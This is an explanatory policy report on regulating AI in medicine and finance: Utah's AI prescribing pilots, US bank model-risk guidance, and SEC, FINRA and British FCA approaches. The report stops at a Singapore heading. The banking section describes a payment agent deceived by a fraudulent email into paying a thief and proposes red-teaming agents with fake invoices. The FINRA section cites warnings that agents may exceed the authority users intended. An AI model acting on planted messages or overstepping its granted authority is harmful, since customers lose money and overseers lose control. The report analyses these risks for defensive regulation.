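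About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where its AI and its physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside security test found potential weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit. The lack of reported incidents is mildly reassuring, but a patient who stays too long on the wrong drug may get worse slowly and never connect the decline to a renewal.

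The company's own physicians supplied the agreement figures, and the office has started an independent review. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, described repeat use as "off the charts." Frequent repeat use is good evidence that patients find the service convenient, but not that they take their medication more reliably or are healthier.

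Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. The office has said it is in no hurry for that change, which would make the existing data less useful because the reviewers tested a more cautious version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor who sits on Utah's advisory group, has warned in *JAMA Health Forum* about such "scope creep," in which a vendor changes a product after approval with less scrutiny than it first received, TechTarget reported.

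If the error rate stayed the same in phase three, 10,000 AI-approved renewals would include about 300 that neither physician would have approved. Reviewing a sample of 5 to 10 percent would catch 15 to 30 of them, after the patients had received the drugs. Like the sampling planned at Garfield Law, this could expose a recurring fault but would protect few of the people affected.

### Whose license, insurance and records

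A licensed physician's name is on every renewal in all three phases. The office says on its website that the licensing standards for these physicians "are untouched" by the pilots. That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement, in which the licensing division promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber. The removal of that promise is not among the contract changes listed on the website.

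| Phase | What a physician does | Whom the division could probably discipline |
|---|---|---|
| One | Approves each renewal in advance | The physician who approved it carelessly |
| Two | Reviews each renewal afterward | A careless reviewer, but not someone who was only the named prescriber |
| Three | Reviews 5 to 10 percent each month | Nobody, for most renewals |

Suppose Ms. Tanner has taken sertraline, an antidepressant, for two years. In the spring, a hospital psychiatrist diagnoses her with bipolar disorder, in which an antidepressant taken alone can trigger a manic episode. In June, she asks Doctronic to renew the sertraline without mentioning the diagnosis. Surescripts shows only that she has filled the prescription regularly.

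In phase one, a physician reads the AI's summary before the renewal goes out. If the summary contains a warning sign, such as weeks of very little sleep, and the physician approves the renewal anyway, the division could treat the approval like any other careless prescription. In phase two, the physician might notice the same sign a few days later and call the patient. In phase three, there is at least a 90 percent chance that no physician reads the summary. The physician named on the label may never have heard of the patient, and the division has agreed not to take action against that physician.

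The promise is defensible because it would be unjust to punish a physician for a decision made by software that the state had authorized. But it means that the physician's name gives Ms. Tanner little protection, though she might reasonably assume that it protects her. The division's main power is over the company. If Doctronic breaks the terms and cannot fix the problem, the state can void the agreement, and the ban on unlicensed practice applies again. Because Doctronic's product depends on the waiver, that could be a heavier penalty for the company than a reprimand is for a physician.

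Ms. Tanner could also sue. The original agreement protected that right but did not mention malpractice insurance. Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited any claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May memo, the office called for removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. Its website now states that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. A self-insured company pays claims from its own money, and a start-up that fails may have none left. English law firms such as Garfield must carry insurance rather than self-insure.

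Mello has called the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when a prescribing error injures a patient. The later terms make it clearer that a patient can recover money, but they do not settle what a court should compare the AI with when deciding whether the renewal was careless. A careful physician with access to the patient's hospital records would have found the diagnosis, but a busy one approving refills from a queue might have missed it too.

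Doctronic must log each step of the AI's decisions for later review, which would help investigators. But the company does not have to give Ms. Tanner a medical record of the renewal. A new doctor might learn from the pharmacy that she received sertraline in June, but not which questions the AI asked her.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, announced that Utah had authorized its AI to diagnose acne and write a patient's first prescription for it. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that the company called this the first such authorization by a US state regulator. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system proposes a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

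In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription. In the second, for up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case at least weekly. In the third, a physician checks a monthly sample of 10 percent of cases, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.

Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, Nolla's plan has numerical targets. To advance, the system must reach 95 percent agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement with its first reviewers would not have met the agreement target. But the test covers only 100 patients, so a system whose true agreement rate was 91 percent would still have about a one in ten chance of scoring 95 percent or higher.

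A first prescription is riskier than a renewal because no clinician has examined the patient and chosen the drug. The state has limited the potential harm by restricting the AI to creams and gels such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, a stronger acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, or treat minors, pregnant patients or severe cases. If the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne, the patient will probably have irritated skin and get the right treatment some weeks late. The office has also tightened its emergency rules for pilots like this one. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to approving every prescription.

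### The FDA, H.R. 238 and licenses for AI

Utah cannot waive federal law, which requires prescriptions to come from a licensed practitioner, and Doctronic's agreement leaves the company subject to all federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also technically bars AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on the FDA choosing not to intervene, which could change under a new commissioner.

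The FDA has been more active with at least one other clinical agent. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which adjusts insulin doses, orders lab tests and checks on patients between visits, according to slides from the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

In January 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the Utah pilot a dangerous step toward autonomous medicine and urged federal regulators not to ignore it. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, has held since 2024 that AI should support physicians' decisions and not replace them. The pilot follows that principle in phase one but not in phase three.

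H.R. 238, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would remove the federal obstacle. An AI system would count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if a state had authorized it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Requiring both state and FDA permission has some merit, because the FDA is better equipped than a state licensing office to evaluate software, while the state can watch how a company uses it. But the bill would leave states to decide who is responsible for a bad prescription.

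Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed licensing AI itself. In *Health Affairs*, he called for common standards to decide when an AI tool is ready to practice, much as medicine standardized the training of physicians. Utah's officials have presented a similar idea to the medical board as one of four possible long-term models. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the licensing division would then enforce standards as it does for physicians. The other three models rely on physician oversight, evidence from structured trials, and monitoring throughout a system's life, respectively.

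If the system held a license, the division could stop every copy at once by suspending it. A license would also set a standard that any company could try to meet, replacing the waiver negotiated with one company. But licensing works for physicians partly because their abilities change slowly after they pass an examination, whereas a vendor can replace a model over a weekend. The license would therefore have to cover a particular version of the system, and any significant change would require new tests. The company would also need to hold insurance and answer for errors, because the threat of losing a license does not deter software.

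State medical boards may get some common advice on these questions. Their federation's 2024 policy assumed that a physician would judge the AI's output, and the workgroup that the federation formed in May 2026 goes beyond that policy. According to mid-2026 minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026), the federation hoped its workgroups could provide guidelines for Utah and other states. The federation had apparently not published any by early December.

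## US bank supervisors leave generative AI out of their 2026 model guidance

Licenses for medical AI would require regulators to test each version of a system. Banks have long done something similar with their own software, a practice called model risk management. For 15 years, American banks followed guidance on it that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted this guidance, known as SR 11-7, in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks still have a duty to operate safely and obey the law whatever software they use, but the agencies left them to work out what careful management of these systems involves.

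### The 2011 guidance

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, but not a database of borrowers' addresses. Wrong estimates can harm a bank, and so can using a sound model for a purpose it does not suit.

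Under the guidance, developers stated a model's purpose, documented its theory and data, and tested it before use. People who had not built the model then validated it by examining its design, comparing its estimates with what later happened, and monitoring it after launch. The agencies also expected "effective challenge," meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to force changes. Each bank kept an inventory of its models and reviewed each one at least once a year.

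Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that a credit card applicant will default, meaning fall 90 days behind within two years. The developers train it on some past customers and test it on others. If the model gives 2,000 of the test customers a 4 percent chance of default, about 80 of them should have defaulted, though random variation could easily put the number anywhere from 63 to 97. If 130 defaulted, the model's estimate is too low for this group.

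A validation team then repeats the test, compares the model with a simpler one and questions its assumptions. It may notice that all the past customers borrowed when unemployment was low. If the challenge is effective, the team can stop the launch or restrict the model to small credit lines, even if the card division objects. After the launch, the bank compares predictions with defaults every quarter. The inventory records the model's owner, purpose and limits so that nobody starts using it for mortgages.

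These steps work because the model gives the same answer to the same input, does one job, and stays the same until the bank changes it. Borrowers also eventually repay or default, which shows whether the estimates were right.

### A language model that drafts replies

Suppose the bank licenses a language model from a vendor to draft replies to customers, and one customer asks for a refund of a $35 overdraft fee. SR 11-7 may not have covered such a system, because the system produces text rather than an estimate.

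Testing is also harder. Many replies would be acceptable, so the bank can't check a draft against a single right answer and needs people or another AI system to grade it. The system may also write a different draft each time it gets the same question. If it misstates the refund policy in 5 percent of its answers to this question, one test will probably find nothing wrong, but 50 of every 1,000 customers who ask will get a false answer unless an employee catches it. The bank can test each question many times, but it can test only the questions it has thought of. It also learns little from later events, because customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to report it.

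Vendor updates can make a validation obsolete. If a full validation takes eight weeks and the vendor replaces the model every six, the bank will never finish validating a version before the vendor replaces it. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version, though usually only for a limited time. Otherwise, the bank can rerun its test questions after each update, which is quicker than a full validation but less thorough.

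Open-ended use complicates the inventory. An employee who uses the tool for questions about fees can also ask it to write to a customer who has fallen behind on a mortgage, where a wrong sentence could do much more harm. The bank can limit the tool to approved tasks but loses some of the flexibility it paid for.

### An agent that moves money

An agent's output is an action, so a bank has to consider what the agent may do as well as how accurate it is. Suppose Ms. Osei tells her bank's agent to pay her bills and keep at least $500 in her checking account. An email that appears to come from her plumber gives new account details, and the agent sends $1,800 to a thief. The agent calculated everything correctly but acted on a false message. Comparing estimates with outcomes is a poor way to find that weakness before launch.

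Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, it will make at least one error in about 18 percent of 20-step tasks. Monitoring may come too late to help. A quarterly review can correct a credit model before the losses grow large, but a thief can withdraw the $1,800 the same day.

The most useful controls are outside the model. The bank can cap each payment, delay payments to new recipients and have an employee ready to stop the agent. SR 11-7 dealt mainly with whether estimates were right and how people used them, so it offered little advice on an agent's permissions. Effective challenge still works, since an independent team can attack the agent with fake invoices and refuse to approve it until it resists them. The inventory also still works if it lists what each agent can do.

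### The April 2026 replacement

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps validation, effective challenge, monitoring and inventories, but mostly describes them as sound or common practice. It defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. A bank may also treat a model as immaterial if little depends on its output, and then do little more than list it and watch for changes.

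The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use unusually many or complex models, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

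A bank will not face "supervisory criticism" merely for not following SR 26-2. Such criticism includes examiners' formal findings about what a bank must fix. The agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 against criticizing banks merely for departing from guidance, so this changed less than it may seem. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner could therefore object to a bank lending $2 billion based on an untested model, but not to a skipped validation step alone.

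The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI, including machine-learning models that produce credit scores.

The boundary will be awkward when a bank combines generative AI with a model the guidance covers. Suppose a language model reads applicants' pay slips and passes an income figure to a credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model and treats the quality of its inputs as part of its risk, but it does not cover the language model. A sensible validator would test both, since misreading a pay slip can lead to a bad loan just as a faulty scoring formula can.

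### What still governs generative AI

In the same footnote, the agencies added that a bank's own risk management practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for tools outside the guidance. A bank therefore cannot treat the exclusion as permission to use these tools without controls. But the agencies did not specify any test, record or approval.

Binding law supports that sentence. Federal agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice, and can fine it in serious cases. But the OCC and the FDIC have adopted a rule that defines such practices. It took effect on November 2, 2026, and directs supervision toward large financial risks and away from paperwork, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Speeds Up Bank Appeals to Keep Finance Fair*. The OCC has also revised its enforcement policy so that it may act against a large or complex bank over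 practices it would tolerate at a community bank, as Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports.

A focus on large financial risks would leave many AI errors to other laws. If the reply-drafting system wrongly denied a $35 refund to 5,000 customers, they would lose $175,000 in total, which would hardly threaten a bank with $50 billion in assets.

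Consumer law fits that case better. Federal law forbids banks from deceiving customers, whether an employee or a language model wrote the false statement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific reasons, either at once or on request. This could be difficult when a language model contributed to the decision, because the explanation it writes afterward may be plausible but not the real reason.

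The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires banks to investigate errors consumers report in electronic payments, and it limits consumers' losses from unauthorized payments. Ms. Osei's case would test the act, because the bank could argue that she authorized the agent to pay her bills. She could answer that she never authorized a payment to a thief and that the bank's system made the mistake. When Congress passed the act in 1978, it did not have to consider bank software that chooses whom to pay.

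Most banks will rent their language models, so guidance on outside vendors also matters. Under SR 26-2, a bank should understand and monitor a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. But SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, so banks have to rely on more general guidance about vendors, which the agencies are now revising. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a proposal from September 11, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows the agencies were still collecting comments in November.

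### The promised request for information

In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies would soon issue a request for information on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request is a published set of questions that anyone may answer. It imposes no duties, but agencies often use the answers to decide whether to write new rules or guidance.

On July 9, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December 2026, so there were no detailed questions to answer yet.

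The agencies asked about AI once before, in March 2021, when they and two other federal regulators sought information on how financial institutions used and governed AI and what difficulties they had with it, according to Reg Report's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). ChatGPT appeared the following year, so the answers are of limited use for the systems banks are adopting now.

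Bankers seem to want the new request. ABA Banking Journal (2026), published by the American Bankers Association, carried a statement welcoming the plan. Earlier comments from the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, suggest how some may answer. In October 2025 it told the White House's science and technology office that model risk management principles should apply to banks' AI. It asked regulators to clarify how, and preferred small changes to a "comprehensive regulatory overhaul." Six months later the agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance.

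### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap on its own by giving its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence" (OCC, 2026). It took the term from a recent executive order and uses it for what the law previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest.

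The framework has 16 components, including permitted uses, human approval, vendors, testing and audit. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences of a failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would not cover that agent even without the AI exclusion, because software that follows fixed rules is not a model.

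Under the framework, a bank may document what an agent can do, which systems it can reach and when a person must review or suspend it, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC calls approval before an action "human-in-the-loop" and monitoring by someone who can intervene in practice "human-on-the-loop." Ms. Osei's bank could require approval for the first payment to any new account and only monitor her regular electricity bill. The approval step would have given someone a chance to question the fake plumber's account details.

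The framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Many probably will anyway, because knowing what examiners may ask gives them good reason to prepare answers. The framework could influence banks much as an ethics opinion influences lawyers.

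It also applies only to the OCC's examiners. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, most of them small, and their umbrella group published its own AI questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. Examiners may therefore ask different questions about the same chatbot depending on which agency supervises the bank. Securities regulators and foreign supervisors have taken other approaches.

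### Prudence, a gap or a poor fit

Commentators disagree about why the agencies excluded generative AI. The charitable explanation is prudence. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article from June, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, but that banks still need to govern it. Guidance can stay in force for a long time, as SR 11-7 did for 15 years, so detailed guidance can do harm if the tests it requires soon become pointless.

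American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about AI agents. It cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks, because it covers all industries and starts from a year when few people used generative AI. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite course from the banking agencies.

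A third possibility is that the agencies knew the old framework did not fit generative AI. In a spring report, the OCC listed a lack of explainability and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). The OCC also expected in that report that banks might use generative and agentic AI more for "material financial decisions," which would make the exclusion matter more each year.

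Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have the tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. SR 26-2 gives this view some support. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance allows banks to judge some models by comparing them with others. It also applies to vendors' models whose workings are secret, so opacity alone cannot explain why it excludes generative AI.

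The OCC's November framework is the best evidence so far, and it counts against the simplest version of each reading. The OCC wrote something useful within seven months by making it easy to revise, so the speed of change was not a good reason to offer nothing in April. The gap is also smaller now, at least for national banks. The old framework partly fits generative AI, since the OCC kept testing, independent challenge and inventories. But the OCC would let banks adapt how often and how independently they test, because these systems vary in their answers and vendors keep updating them. Its advice on permissions and on stopping an agent also goes well beyond checking estimates.

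If the agencies excluded generative AI out of prudence, they can be expected to issue their request for information soon and follow it with guidance as practices settle. Data from banks would give better evidence of whether the exclusion left a serious gap. If it did, similar banks would be using very different controls for the same task, and some would have almost none. To test whether full model validation suits language models, researchers could compare the later error rates of models that went through it with those of models at similar banks that used lighter checks. If the validated models failed just as often, full validation would be adding expense without making them safer.

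Almost none of this evidence is public, largely because bank examinations are confidential. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that regulators said they were assessing AI risks in financial services, according to The Daily Record (2026). This describes what regulators were doing, not how well banks controlled their systems.

News reports describe some of what examiners have asked since then. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express) reported that in June 2026 regulators were questioning banks about AI in writing and in conversation, but were not yet telling them what to do. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that by October three American regulators were asking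 whether banks used Chinese AI, whether they used agents for cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

Asking questions helps only if examiners can act on bad answers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. The concern is reasonable for agents, because examiners who find that a payment agent has no spending limit should be able to demand one before the agent causes the bank any financial harm.

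Enforcement orders may not reveal much either, because a charge under a general duty may barely mention AI, as with charges against engineers. The agencies could instead publish anonymous totals, such as how many large banks test a vendor's update before using it with customers.

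## Securities and conduct regulators: the SEC, FINRA, Britain and Singapore

American bank supervisors left generative AI out of SR 26-2, their guidance on models. Regulators of brokers, investment advisers and insurers have mostly tried to cover it, in different ways. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on firms' technology and then withdrew it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) apply duties that firms already have. Singapore's central bank has written guidelines for AI, and the European Union has passed a binding statute and postponed part of it. Many multinational firms answer to several of these regulators, so comparing the regulators' approaches is fairer than comparing the rules for lawyers with those for physicians.

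### The SEC's rule on predictive data analytics

Suppose a trading app earns $3 when a customer trades options and 10 cents when the customer buys an ordinary fund. Its software learns which notifications bring in the most money and starts sending options tips to people who would do better with the fund. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule to prevent this. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes the aim as stopping firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investors' expense.

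A firm would have had to evaluate every "covered technology" it used with investors, test it before use and periodically afterward, and identify any way the technology took the firm's own interests into account. If the technology put those interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to "eliminate or neutralize" the conflict, according to Stinson's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers*. For example, the trading app could have removed revenue from the software's goals. The firm would also have needed written policies, an annual review and records of each evaluation.

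Disclosing the conflict to investors would not have been enough. Under existing law, an investment adviser can often address a conflict by disclosing it fully and obtaining the client's informed consent. But the SEC doubted that investors could meaningfully consent to a conflict built into software that they could not see and that kept changing.

A 2022 settlement shows what the rule would have added. Three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million over an automated advice service. The SEC found that the service held part of clients' money in cash, on which Schwab earned interest, and that Schwab had misled clients about why. Existing law was enough to punish the misleading statements, but Schwab could probably have kept the arrangement if it had described it accurately. The 2023 proposal might have required Schwab to change the portfolios themselves.

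The definition of covered technology caused most of the trouble. It included any "function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" (quoted in *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*) that predicts or steers how people invest or what results they get, whether or not it uses AI. The SEC's proposal gave the example of a spreadsheet that uses past market correlations to suggest how to divide a client's money between shares and bonds. An adviser with 40 such spreadsheets, each needing five hours of evaluation a year, would have spent 200 hours a year on tools that nobody considered dangerous. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens."

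The SEC had reason to define the term broadly, since a firm could otherwise have used a simple formula to steer customers and escaped the rule. But it then imposed the same demanding duties on every tool it covered. It could instead have regulated the conduct directly by forbidding firms to rank or promote investments according to the firms' own revenue, whatever technology they used. That rule would have covered the trading app but not the spreadsheets, and it would not have required a definition of technology.

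On June 12, 2025, the SEC announced that it was withdrawing this proposal and 13 others. According to the SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, it does not intend to issue final versions and would need a new proposal to pursue any of them. The breadth of the definition was only part of the reason. The SEC's previous leadership had planned to revise the proposal after the criticism, but a new chair, Paul Atkins, took office before that happened and dropped proposals on many subjects, including shareholder votes. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence about the risk of a slow rulemaking that runs past an election than about AI-specific rules in general.

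### FINRA's supervision rule

FINRA is a private body under SEC oversight that can fine, suspend or expel brokers and their firms. While the SEC was proposing a rule, FINRA kept to surveys, examination findings and guidance on existing rules, an approach that Debevoise's *FINRA Issues Brief Reminder on Managing Generative AI Risk in Supervisory Tools* (2024) calls "more traditional". In June 2024, FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The notice created no new duties.

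The most important of these is Rule 3110, on supervision. Each firm must have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm must write down its procedures, assign every broker to a qualified supervisor, inspect its offices and review correspondence with customers. A registered principal, a supervisor with a further license, must review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. If a firm uses generative AI for supervision, for instance to pick out suspicious emails, FINRA expects its procedures to cover the tool's accuracy, the quality and privacy of its data, and model risk management. Under Rule 2210, a chatbot's messages to customers must be as fair and balanced as a broker's.

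Rule 3110, like the lawyers' Rule 5.3, is hard to apply to software because it requires firms to supervise "associated persons," and an AI agent is not a person. A firm can still breach the rule by letting its employees deploy an agent without adequate controls. It is less clear how a principal should review an agent's work. If an agent makes 6,000 trades a day and each review takes a minute, the firm needs 100 hours of review for every day of trading. Firms with large volumes already use software to flag unusual trades for a person to examine, but the software catches only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to look for.

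Review after the fact can also come too late. In August 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million under the market access rule of 2010, which requires brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. That rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent chooses the trades. It suits AI agents better than Rule 3110 does because its controls check orders before they leave the firm.

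Advice has no equivalent of an order limit. Suppose an AI agent recommends that a 68-year-old customer put $200,000 into an annuity with a penalty for cashing it in within seven years. The firm must have a reasonable basis for believing that this is in his best interest. A supervisor could ask a human broker whether the customer had mentioned needing money for a new roof, but would need a complete log to check whether he had told an AI agent. A firm could let the agent answer questions about fees by itself and require a licensed adviser to approve any product that locks up a customer's money.

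FINRA discussed agents more directly in its annual oversight report of December 2025. It warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user intended, or reason through so many steps that nobody can reconstruct a decision. It suggested that firms track what agents do, restrict their access and decide where a person must take part. These suggestions are sensible, but FINRA did not specify how many of an agent's trades a principal must read.

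FINRA has gone further with older technology. Since 2017, brokerage employees who are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares have had to register and pass an examination, which allows FINRA to discipline them. This requirement would help less with AI agents because most brokers will buy the underlying model from vendors, whose engineers do not work for the brokers.

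### Named managers in Britain

Britain has no AI-specific rules for financial firms. The FCA relies mainly on two general frameworks. One is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, charge fair prices, explain products clearly and support customers after the sale. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests that the duty could lead firms to be open about their use of AI and to check that it does not discriminate against vulnerable customers.

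The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes individuals answerable as well. Each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business for which he or she is responsible. To penalize a manager under the statutory duty of responsibility, the FCA must prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened;
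3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop it.

Below the senior managers, firms must certify each year that certain other employees are fit for their jobs, including those who approve trading algorithms.

Suppose an AI assistant at a mortgage lender tells 8,000 customers that they can repay early without a charge, and the lender then charges them. Ms. Grant, the senior manager responsible for customer service, would have a good defense if she had seen test results on questions about charges, appointed a competent person to run the system, and stopped it when complaints rose. Her defense would be poor if complaints had risen from 20 a week to 90 and she had waited two months to ask why. She does not have to read the assistant's replies or understand its code, and the FCA cannot penalize her merely because the error happened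 in her area of responsibility.

A British regulator has already used the regime to fine a manager who relied on a technology supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's supervisory arm fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. TSB had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's word that its agent is safe could face a similar charge. However, the fine came five years after the failure, which is a very long time in AI.

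What counts as reasonable is less clear when managers cannot fully understand the system. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46 percent of firms that used AI reported only a partial understanding of it, mostly because outside companies had built the models. Parliament's Treasury Committee examined this uncertainty in an inquiry that received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. In January 2026 the committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and markets to harm. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand the systems they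 oversee. The committee also wanted stress tests for market shocks caused by automated systems. HFW's *AI in financial services* notes that the committee cannot impose these measures.

The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied in April. The Treasury agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA has continued to defend its approach. In July it called its reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime "critical" to keeping up with a rapidly changing technology.

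That statement accompanied the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board had requested from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The review drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) reports that one in five British adults was open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. Mills found the existing framework sound enough to build on, but wrote in *The Mills Review* that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework."

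Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that none of the firms and groups that responded asked the FCA to change its accountability model. This is decent evidence that firms can work with the model, but weaker evidence that it protects customers, since regulated firms have an interest in avoiding new rules. CMS's *The Mills Review* says that Mills left open what "reasonable steps" means for highly autonomous systems. That is one of the questions the committee most wanted answered.

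The FCA could supply one without a new rule by publishing worked examples, such as how quickly a manager in Ms. Grant's position should react to a rise in complaints. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that a paper on good and poor practice was expected by the end of 2026, and that the FCA would review within three to six months which activities fall under its authority. That review could matter to someone who asks a general chatbot where to invest a pension, because the company behind the chatbot may have no senior manager whom the FCA can question.

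Individual accountability also works poorly for harm that no single firm causes. If 12 brokers use agents built on the same model, and the agents all misread an announcement and sell the same bond, its price could collapse even though every manager had tested the agent carefully. Mills wrote that risks shift toward such system-wide harm as AI moves from recommending to acting. The committee's stress tests would address this harm more directly than another explanation of what counts as reasonable steps.

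### Singapore's guidelines for AI

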